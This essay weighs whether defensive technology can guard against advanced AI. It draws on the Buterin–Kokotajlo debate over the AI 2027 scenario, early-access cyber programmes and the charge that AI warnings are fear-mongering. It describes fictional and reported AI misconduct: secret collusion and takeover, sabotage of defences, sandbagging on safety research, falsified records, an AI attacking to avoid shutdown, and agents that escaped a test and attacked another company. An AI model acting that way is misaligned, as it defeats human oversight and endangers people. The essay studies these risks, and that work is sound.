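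A pause of this kind would give people time for some defences. Eleven months was enough to test a COVID-19 vaccine, and two years would have been enough to give half the world a first dose. Buterin believes a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. The COVID-19 effort suggests a smaller multiple, since the previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps. But algorithms would keep improving during the pause. The cost of matching GPT-3 reportedly fell to a tenth in two years, and at that rate a developer left with a tenth of its computing power would have made up the loss by the end of a two-year pause.

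The switch would also take time to spread, because chips already in use don't contain it. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling every nine months. If every new chip contained the switch from tomorrow, that growth continued and the old chips kept running, chips with the switch would make up 90 per cent of total capacity after about two and a half years and 99 per cent after five. Governments would have to agree on the scheme very soon for it to help in a three-year scenario. In the meantime they could order large data centres to shut down, but Buterin thinks legal orders would make exemptions easier than the switch would.

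Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Both are controls on AI or the people who build and use it. He therefore accepts that, if timelines are short, other technologies would need to be combined with special caution about AI, which contradicts the strong form of the claim.

### Giving defenders a head start

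Less drastic measures can also give defenders more time. In a staged release, a company makes a model available to successively larger groups. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is better than nothing, but WannaCry spread through computers that still lacked a repair more than eight weeks after it became available. Governments could try to enforce much longer delays, but this could be difficult. Nuclear non-proliferation has taken a lot of effort, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, even though nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical material that inspectors can track.

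Governments can help with production by promising to buy in advance. In July 2020 the American government promised to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine if regulators authorised it, which gave the company a reason to manufacture before it knew the trial results. A similar promise could create a market for broad vaccines or respirators that nobody needs yet. But stockpiles have to be renewed. When mpox spread in 2022, the American stockpile had only about 2,400 ready-to-use doses of its newest smallpox vaccine, which also protects against mpox, because millions of earlier doses had expired.

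The best test of early access so far is Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Under Project Glasswing, selected organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla warned other teams that they might have to put everything else aside to do the same. A small supplier of hospital software may not have enough staff to do that.

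Some of those flaws would have come to light anyway. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report, reproduces a summary of a study that tried to measure the difference. Thirteen large American firms with access disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than the researchers would have expected from the record of 267 Chinese technology firms, which were barred from the programme. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 per cent. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because those firms are more like the participants, but Anthropic chose the participants and they may already have been improving faster. The study also counted flaws disclosed, and customers may not all have installed the repairs.

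Defenders' head start lasted about four months. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, though they work at Anthropic and so have a commercial interest in the comparison. Mediafax also reports that in tests by the company Vals, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of its objectives in simulated break-ins, compared with 73 per cent for an open DeepSeek model. An attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. By then, early access therefore gave defenders only a modest advantage in ability and no advantage in price.

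Restricting access puts defenders outside the programme at a disadvantage. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A hospital or water company is unlikely to be among the first partners for a restricted model, although it benefits when Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a product it uses.

In October 2026, developers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called the month "Black October". Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes overworked emergency teams and a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open from the start, because little seemed to have changed since GLM-5.3 became available. After the October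 disclosures he still largely agreed, though nervously. The disruption had mostly affected organisations that run large digital services, and public infrastructure had not gone down.

That is evidence against the most alarming short-term predictions, but weaker evidence that the restrictions were unnecessary, because GLM-5.3 arrived after four months of unusually intense patching. An attacker with an open copy of Mythos Preview in April would have faced a version of Firefox without most of those 423 fixes.

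## Whether defences hold against an AI that plans around them

Mythos Preview helped Mozilla by finding flaws in Firefox and reporting them. Defenders can't count on that kind of help if people lose control of AI, because the most capable system may be the attacker. It could study the filters, vaccines and software that people rely on, some of which it might have designed, and choose a plan that avoids them.

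Buterin and Kokotajlo argued about this problem in July 2025, when they debated AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others had published that April. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has two endings. In the worse one, the companies' superintelligent AIs are misaligned (they pursue aims their developers did not intend) and secretly cooperate against humans. Together they design a successor, Consensus-1, which takes control of a vast robot economy. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with quietly spreading biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

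### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin objects that AI 2027's scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. By then, he thinks, people might well wear a device that makes and injects a treatment as soon as they are exposed to a new infection or poison. He leaves aside whether superintelligence is near and whether it would be dangerous by default.

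He calls each of the AI's three main weapons "far from a slam-dunk". He relies on his combination of air, quarantine and immunity measures to counter pathogens, and on defenders eventually finding software flaws before attackers do to counter hacking. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person, could not write secure code for critical systems, superintelligence would be much less powerful than it is in the scenario. Against persuasion, he wants personal AI assistants and a more fragmented internet, so that no single channel reaches everybody.

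Buterin says his countermeasures would protect more than a small group of enthusiasts only under three conditions:

1. Local authorities run physical security, including protection against pathogens and drones, and the attacking AI does not control all of them.
2. The attacking AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
3. The attacking AI does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

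He thinks the first condition could go either way. Some countries have centralised police forces and others have local ones. Governments could all come to depend on one contractor, or they could choose locally developed and open-source systems. He believes pessimists are too quick to give up on the other two conditions.

The condition about public information may be harder to meet than his discussion of persuasion suggests. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's system, Agent-5, gives officials excellent advice, trades favours and argues that it can be trusted, which many of them already believe. The story does not depend on an AI that can talk anyone into anything, and AI 2027 says it would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. An assistant that flags false claims would not help much against an adviser whose claims are mostly true. People in the story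 also stop listening to warnings because earlier predictions of disaster did not come true.

### Deterrence by partial failure

Buterin hopes that the risk of partial failure would deter a powerful AI. This would not require people to be able to win a war with it.

A simple model shows why this could work. Suppose the AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 80, and the result of a failed attack at 0. An attack that succeeds with probability *p* is worth 100*p* to it, so it attacks only if *p* is above 80 per cent. Defences that cut the chance of success from 95 to 70 per cent would prevent the attack, even though they would probably fail if the AI attacked anyway. Reducing the chance of success by this much is much easier than stopping nearly every attack.

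The result depends on how much the AI has to lose. If its developer were about to shut it down, it might value its present position at only 10, and a 70 per cent chance of success would be far more than it needed. Deterrence also fails if the AI underestimates the defences.

Deterrence may also only postpone an attack. In December 2027 of the scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but it holds back because humans might still be able to switch it off. Consensus-1 later waits unusually long because it can improve its chances by gathering more power. In effect, the scenario already includes deterrence, and people do not use the more than two years it gives them. Deterrence lasts only if defences improve at least as fast as the AI's ability to defeat them.

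Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts part of Buterin's criticism. He expects real events to be much messier than the scenario, which was meant to be short and simple, and can imagine a war instead of one clean strike. But he distinguishes between surviving the first strike and winning the war. A power grid that no AI could hack would help France survive the strike. To win, France would also have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. If the first strike partly failed, that might then only delay defeat, although an AI that expected a long and damaging war would still have some reason not to start one.

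### Who would build the defences

Buterin's argument depends on a second-strongest AI that works for the defenders. Kokotajlo replies that by 2030 there might not be one. He imagines the leading companies absorbing their rivals, forming partnerships with them or driving them out of business during 2028. New medicines and machines would still appear, but nearly all of them would come from AIs that shared the same misaligned goals. Those AIs would also design Buterin's wearable device and make sure it failed when it mattered.

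Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made the point more generally in a comment on Kokotajlo's post, saying that the AIs could fail to invent a defence that would block a takeover, or could produce a poor version of it. Another commenter, Viliam, suggested that an AI might prepare one unusual virus, sell filters that stop every other virus, and keep a list of the customers so that it knew whom to kill by other means.

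An ordinary air filter would be difficult to sabotage, as Viliam seems to suspect, because filters trap particles by size and anyone with a particle counter can test them. A vaccine, or software that searches sewage for engineered genes, would be easier to sabotage because a buyer can't easily tell what the designer left out. Simple equipment that people already understand is therefore the safest from sabotage, but people would be least able to check the most impressive technologies on Buterin's list.

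Kokotajlo expects that a misaligned AI could disguise its sabotage by funding many defensive projects very publicly and neglecting only those that would stop it. He compares this with OpenAI, which could do much more to prevent a few people from gaining unaccountable power through AI. Hardly anyone treats this failure as proof of bad intentions, because people don't agree on exactly what OpenAI should do. Similarly, in AI 2027, a system called Agent-4 does most of its safety research properly and holds back only on the small part that might expose it.

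If an AI works on 100 defensive projects and sabotages three, inspectors who check ten at random have only a 27 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three. Even then, they must distinguish sabotage from ordinary failure, which is common.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, proposed a better check in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. OpenBrain's employees do not want to die, so they could ask the AI for its 50 most promising defensive ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts thought of something excellent that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop. Davidson doubted that a company would make this much effort and was unsure how much it would help, but he was still more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

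Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought that pressure from all of OpenBrain's staff would have a substantial effect. He compared it to pressure on a company from the government and most of civil society, whereas Kokotajlo's analogy was closer to a few non-profits complaining. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he had imagined leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how an AI company would behave, and filters and vaccines cannot change that.

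Davidson's check also has a technical limit, because it reveals only ideas that human experts can have. It would work less well the further an AI's abilities exceeded theirs. AI 2027 describes a test that does not need experts to know the right answer. Agent-3, an older AI in charge of testing Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves some of their safety research. Noise ought to make the research worse, so it seems to have disrupted a deliberate effort to do the work badly. But the evidence is circumstantial, and with DeepCent two months behind, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

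### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Demski also objects that a superintelligent AI would probably choose a better method than any that people can describe. AI 2027 uses biological weapons because a concrete story needs some method. Showing that this method might fail doesn't show that every method would. Viliam also pointed out that an AI would have no reason to use only one. It could spread a virus, poison the drinking water and send drones on the same day, so that people prepared for one attack died in another.

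This is a strong objection to anyone who claims that a particular set of defences makes them safe. But it cannot show that an attack would succeed, because the same argument would apply to any defences people built. Even a very clever plan needs time, materials and access to its victims. The objection weakens the strong form of the claim about defensive technology more than it weakens Buterin's narrower conclusion that human extinction would not be inevitable.

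### How much a six-month lead is worth

Even if a trustworthy rival existed, Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lag would probably be too long. The leading AI could think of an attack the defenders had missed, or undermine their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of their AIs would have to be trustworthy, and he expects the extra work of making it so would put its company more than three months behind.

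Davidson answers that large physical projects take years, so a six-month delay seems tolerable. Kokotajlo accepts part of this reasoning. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said the main obstacle to an AI in a data centre influencing the real world is its need for physical bodies and infrastructure.

The scenario's robot economy would double in about a year if it had to grow without help from the human economy. At that speed, a six-month lead would give one side about 1.4 times as many robots as an equally fast rival, which is an advantage but not an overwhelming one. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would give it 64 times as many. The gap in research could be much larger. In September 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, so a rival six months behind at that pace would have 26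 years of research to catch up on. The scenario predicts that this pace will soon run into limits, and its figures are invented for a story, but they show that a six-month lead could matter far more in one kind of contest than in another.

Davidson's point is therefore strongest for attacks that require factories, such as an invasion by robots. A biological attack needs far less construction than the defence against it. The attacker might need one laboratory and a way to spread the pathogen, while the defenders have to equip schools, homes and buses. Slow physical deployment would then favour the attacker unless the defenders had started early.

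A related problem is that Buterin's personal assistants, running on people's own devices, would probably rely on open models, which already lag months behind the best closed ones. If AI progress became much faster, the same lag in months would leave an assistant much further behind in ability than it is now when another AI tried to persuade the assistant's owner.

### Hardening targets or stopping attackers

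Buterin wants defenders to focus more on making buildings, computers and people harder for anyone to harm, and less on finding dangerous people or AIs and stopping them before they attack. He calls the first approach "armor the sheep" and the second "hunt down all the wolves". He complains that discussions of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power with universal surveillance could protect everyone.

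He gives two reasons for preferring armour. First, without a dominant power, one country's attempt to hunt down threats everywhere may frighten the others. An American system that could disable any data centre in the world would threaten people in Beijing in a way that an air filter in Washington does not. Second, central control is dangerous if a misaligned AI captures it. An AI that took over a worldwide surveillance network would know where everyone was, whereas one that took over a city's air filters could turn them off in that city.

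Kokotajlo wrote that this might be the only one of Buterin's policy recommendations he disagreed with. He would also choose armour if it were enough, but sometimes it isn't feasible. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everybody enough body armour to make murder impossible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, so the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy. It might be acceptable for weaker ones to be misaligned.

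Murder illustrates the limits of armour, but also what policing requires. The police are usually much stronger than a murderer, and society survives the murders they fail to prevent. They might not be stronger than a superintelligent AI, and society might not survive a failure to stop one. Policing such an AI after it had escaped would require an even stronger AI that people could trust. If people could not build one, they would have to stop dangerous systems before anyone finished developing them.

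Kokotajlo favours this earlier kind of policing, through international regulation of AGI development. He says it would create a central authority only in roughly the sense that the United Nations Security Council is one. Noah Weinberger, a commenter who had studied political science, doubted such an agreement would have any force, because the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions and two of them, the United States and China, are racing to build AGI.

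Kokotajlo and Buterin agree on much else. Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines would leave more room for defensive technology and that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward. Buterin still wants to slow the development of superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on advanced computer hardware, and supports alignment work and more openness from AI companies. Neither thinks good defences would make special caution about AI unnecessary.

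### How many capable AIs exist and whether people can trust any of them

The main disagreement is about what kind of world the defences would have to work in. Buterin pictures several AIs of similar ability, with at least one on the defenders' side, while Kokotajlo and Demski picture a single AI or a coalition that is far ahead and entirely misaligned. A person could therefore accept everything Buterin says about air filters and secure software and still agree with Kokotajlo about the outcome.

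Having more AI projects makes it more likely that at least one produces a trustworthy AI, but also that at least one does not. Suppose five projects each have a 20 per cent chance of producing a trustworthy AI. If their outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one trustworthy AI is 67 per cent, and the probability of at least one untrustworthy AI is over 99.9 per cent. Demski warns that companies train their AIs with similar methods and data. If this made all five projects succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one trustworthy AI would fall to 20 per cent.

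The worst case for defensive technology is one dominant AI that is untrustworthy, as in the worse ending of AI 2027. Buterin's condition about physical security would fail almost immediately, because the same AI would advise or control every authority. Defences that people had installed earlier and could operate by hand might save lives, but would probably not return control to humans. Buterin largely agrees, writing that defence is unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead".

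One dominant AI that people could trust would make a good defender, because it could design vaccines, repair software and stop weaker AIs from causing harm. But people would be safe mainly because somebody had solved the alignment problem, and they would have nothing to fall back on if the AI's aims later changed. They would also depend on whoever controlled it. Buterin expects political pressure to give such a system a military role, which could make some ways of keeping it aligned less effective. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which Davidson co-wrote, concludes with great uncertainty that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

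Buterin's approach works best with several capable AIs, at least one of which is trustworthy. That AI could check the others' code and vaccine designs, warn people about manipulation and help build defences that the others had neglected. Davidson thinks Buterin's argument should make people more hopeful about a world where only one company solves alignment. However, people would have to know which company had succeeded. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, commented that being able to judge whether an AI is aligned seems more important than being able to build an aligned human-level AI.

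AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores this case in another scenario. Two American companies begin 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain, but they lose ground over the summer and merge in October. The merged company's AI, Elara-3, is more trustworthy than OpenBrain's Agent-4. The American government makes the two AIs test each other for a week. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has already altered its own records and points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The government still decides to shut Agent-4 down, a better decision than OpenBrain's committee makes in the original story.

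By then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with DeepCent's AI. It later puts copies online for any government to use. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, the story ends with humanity keeping Earth while the two misaligned AIs take the stars. If so, having a trustworthy rival saves people's lives, but humanity still loses most of its future.

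Kokotajlo helped to shape this scenario, so it is not independent support for his views. He had challenged Buterin to write a rival version, running to about 2035, in which the misaligned AIs fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the protective assistants. In his view, nobody could make them until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. This objection is fair, because the order of events is the difficult part of Buterin's argument. To answer it usefully, someone would have to say which organisation builds each defence, with which AI, and before what date.

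The remaining possibility is that there are several capable AIs and none of them is trustworthy. Finnveden thinks they would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Governments might use AIs from different companies in different military units so that no single system controlled the whole army, but this would not help much if all the AIs were misaligned and could cooperate. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 show that supposedly isolated AIs can work together without permission. They all belonged to one developer, though, so the incident is weaker evidence about AIs from rival companies.

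Some commenters thought humans could break up such an alliance. GideonF suggested offering one AI 80 per cent of all future resources if it helped defeat the other two, when an equal split would give it only a third. Davidson added that a single defector could expose the plot, and that people can make their promises more believable by putting them into law. AIs that are deceiving humans and breaking the law together have less reason to trust one another, and successful revolutionaries have often turned on their allies.

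Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither enforce such a bargain nor check that the AI was keeping it. In Ruthenis's view, the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful, and any tool it gave them for checking would contain a flaw they could not find. Finnveden also put the chance that humans would make a large enough offer below 50 per cent, even if such an offer would work. He expected the AIs to make sure that each kept some bargaining power after a takeover, so that they did not have to rely on promises.

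AI 2027 describes one way they might do this. The two sides gradually replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor while monitoring each other's progress. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. This works only if the AIs can reliably align a successor, which humans cannot yet do.

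Misaligned AIs might also hold one another in check because they fail to cooperate. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include this among the ways humanity could survive, but they doubt it would last. New abilities would keep shifting the balance, and small risks add up over time. A stand-off with a 1 per cent chance of breaking down each year would have a 63 per cent chance of breaking down within a century.

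## The charge that warnings about AI are fear-mongering

Many people dismiss scenarios like AI 2027 as fear-mongering without discussing air filters or the number of competing AIs. Max More made the same charge in his reply to Bill Joy in 2000. More recently, the editors of the journal Nature wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines.

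The word covers four separate charges, which need different evidence. Only the charge of exaggeration bears directly on whether the danger is real.

| Charge | Evidence that would support it | What it would show about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| People who warn exaggerate the danger | A step on the route to catastrophe that could not happen, or a defence that would reliably stop it | The danger is smaller than they claim |
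| They profit from warning | Warnings that bring in money, or that stop when they become costly | Their word deserves less trust, though their arguments may still be sound |
| They distract people from present harms | Less concern, money or legislation for present harms after the warnings | Nothing, because a real danger can also be a distraction |
| Earlier technological alarms proved false | A high failure rate among similar warnings that nobody acted on | A little, because it suggests a starting estimate |

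*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a broader survey, sorts objections to AI risk into six groups: priorities, technical issues, AI safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The objection that short-term problems matter more comes under priorities. The technical group includes claims that superintelligence is impossible and that people can always switch a machine off. If either claim were true, the warnings would be exaggerated. None of the groups covers profit, perhaps because few executives of AI companies were then signing public warnings. Yampolskiy compares scepticism about AI risk with climate change denial. The comparison is unfair to the sceptics, since the consensus he appeals to is largely among AI safety researchers. He concedes that the evidence is weaker for superintelligent systems, which don't yet exist and so can't be tested.

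### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI. He accused both of racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself and of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

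Critics replied within days, with differing charges. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued on 10 September that nobody had shown how AI would kill everyone, and that a decade of such talk had made the AI companies richer and more powerful (Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). The science writer Philip Ball complained that journalists had failed to challenge unsupported claims that hid real problems (Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*). Natasha Lennard, a columnist at The Intercept, thought it hardly mattered what the executives believed, because talk of extinction gave them a convenient way to avoid discussing harms that AI already causes (Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*). The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx compared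 Coxon's story to the plot of a science fiction film and doubted that the industry could be trusted to say where its technology was heading.

Marcus and Ball both reject the popular idea that Coxon's posts were a publicity stunt. Marcus defends him against false stories about his career and treats his posts as useful testimony about what people inside the companies think. Sincere people can still be wrong, but a warning's resemblance to a film is not evidence that it is wrong.

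### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Marcus thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he doubts that one that wanted to take over could kill every human. He says that people who warn of this underestimate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. He calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt to explain how it could happen, but finds its account of extinction unconvincing. AI 2027 describes a complete route to extinction, although Buterin disputes it. Marcus can fairly ask for a route that survives criticism, because the people who warn are making the claim. But refuting one route doesn't rule out the others.

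Ball objects that Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air". The newsletter Big Technology likewise calls the risk unquantifiable and says a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, but extinction caused by AI is unlike anything in the past. Earlier accidents that killed many people, for example, don't help predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

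Hubinger's estimate is not unusual among specialists. Aaron Scher of MIRI said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view in a survey of AI researchers was roughly a 10 per cent chance of everyone's death. Another survey of AI researchers found a median of 5 per cent for outcomes such as human extinction. Combining many guesses does not make them reliable when all the respondents lack the same information. A reassuring estimate, such as one in a million, is no easier to justify, so governments have to decide what to do without a reliable figure.

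When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Ball thought this was a weak answer. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames OpenAI's poor security. Its engineers had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Ball thinks the phrase "gone rogue" shifts responsibility from the company to its software. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay by two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism, adds that training had rewarded the agents for undetected cheating and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and compares tests like OpenAI's with flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. The comparison is less reassuring because the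 agents left the test and attacked another company.

Blaming human error also removes less of the danger than it seems to. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this reasoning the "Argument from Human Frailty". According to the argument, AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, foolish or malicious, and people already have good reasons to guard against those failings, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most. They add that if a defender counts every possible mistake as human frailty, the argument becomes trivially true and gives no practical guidance. And if a superintelligent AI is dangerous, people may get only one chance to handle it right.

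Another argument is that people will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and others argue that a superintelligence would have to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could rely on checkpoints after a superintelligence exists, since it might be able to manipulate people or find other ways to get resources. Pinker's checkpoint comes earlier and is much more promising, but it is an odd reason to dismiss warnings, since people are more likely to leave a dangerous machine unbuilt if they have been warned about it.

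*p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a more useful distinction, between extinction and catastrophe. It cites a 2025 RAND study which concluded that AI could not cause extinction by nuclear war, because there are too few warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people could die. According to the same study, an AI could plausibly make enough powerful greenhouse gases in secret to end humanity. The essay objects that an AI able to take over that much industry could presumably build more warheads too. It concludes that extinction is the wrong standard, because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or conscious.

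That conclusion counts against some of the most dramatic warnings, but it doesn't support the strong form of the claim about other technologies. An attack that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe even if humanity survived. Someone who shows that extinction is unlikely still has to show that defences would prevent disasters on that scale.

### Who gains from the warnings

The companies' behaviour gives people good reason to be suspicious. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies published papers in June 2026 calling for a global slowdown. In the same fortnight, both released new flagship models and filed to sell shares to the public.

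A warning that AI could destroy civilisation might work as advertising for an AI company, because it implies that the company's product is powerful. It might also benefit large companies by encouraging rules that they can afford to follow and small ones can't, a concern that TVW attributes to sceptics. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers the capture and centralised control of AI a bigger danger than a machine takeover.

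Marcus claims that venture capitalists invest billions more every time somebody warns that AI will kill everyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. ChatGPT had just appeared, and it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Marcus has a better case when he accuses people who fear AI of helping the leading companies grow, because people who had publicly worried about dangerous AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic.

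The usual answer to the charge that such warnings are marketing is that they hurt the companies. Big Technology argues that Coxon's and Hubinger's posts encouraged politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. As marketing, it says, the posts would be "a massive failure". Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings.

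Anthropic nevertheless went public ten weeks later in the largest share offering ever, worth $81 billion. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and that its value was $1.3 trillion at the end of the first day of trading. The warnings had not frightened investors away. We can't tell from the sale whether the warnings attracted investors or lowered the price, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

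Anthropic's investor presentation shows how one fact can serve as both a warning and a sales pitch. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) describes a chart in the presentation that shows Anthropic getting more from the same computing power when it trains models. Coxon called the improvement faster than exponential and said the chart was an important factor in his resignation. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told investors that such gains could come even faster as Claude began to discover them by itself. This is a form of the self-improvement that Coxon wants the company to refuse to pursue. The chart is weak evidence of how fast training is actually improving, since its vertical axis has no numbers and a footnote calls the positions of the points illustrative. One researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of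 Technology dismissed the chart as having no content, while a former Anthropic employee said the footnote was ordinary legal language.

Coxon's interests are mixed. He left Anthropic before his shares had fully vested but still owns a stake in OpenAI, which could lose value if governments do what he asks. In November he promised to donate the full value of that stake to AI safety organisations. Big Technology points out that whistleblowers can also gain book deals, podcast appearances and jobs with campaign groups.

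People who dismiss the danger have interests too. Yampolskiy observes that AI researchers whose careers and shares depend on development continuing unobstructed have an incentive to believe their products are safe, and recalls that tobacco companies denied for years that cigarettes were harmful. Swoboda and colleagues note that technology executives have played down risks more often than they have exaggerated them. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers said that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety problems. A company that wanted to advertise the danger would have had little reason to silence those employees.

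A financial motive is a good reason to check someone's claims, and it matters most when nobody else can check them. Coxon's account of what his colleagues privately believe rests on his word and theirs. But other people can test whether a filter can stop a pathogen or whether a model can break into a network.

### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Ball lists fraud, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, copyright breaches and fake videos that undermine democracy as problems that urgently need legislation. An essay in Prospect adds the energy used by data centres, job losses and the industry's political power. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, a science policy specialist at University College London, who fears that rules built around a "future fantasy" would replace the hard work of governing existing technology. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the executives issued their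 warnings just as people across the political spectrum began to oppose data centres and AI in classrooms.

The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, randomly dividing participants into four groups. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, one read about immediate harms, one read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

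The table shows how the items about existential threats changed the average rating, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Experiment 1 (3,000 people) | Experiment 2 (3,000 people) | Experiment 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
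| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the warnings distracted people, the last three rows should contain negative numbers, but only one does. That negative effect narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Most of the positive effects on immediate harms were not significant after that correction either, so the experiments don't show that warnings about extinction reliably increase concern about present problems. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

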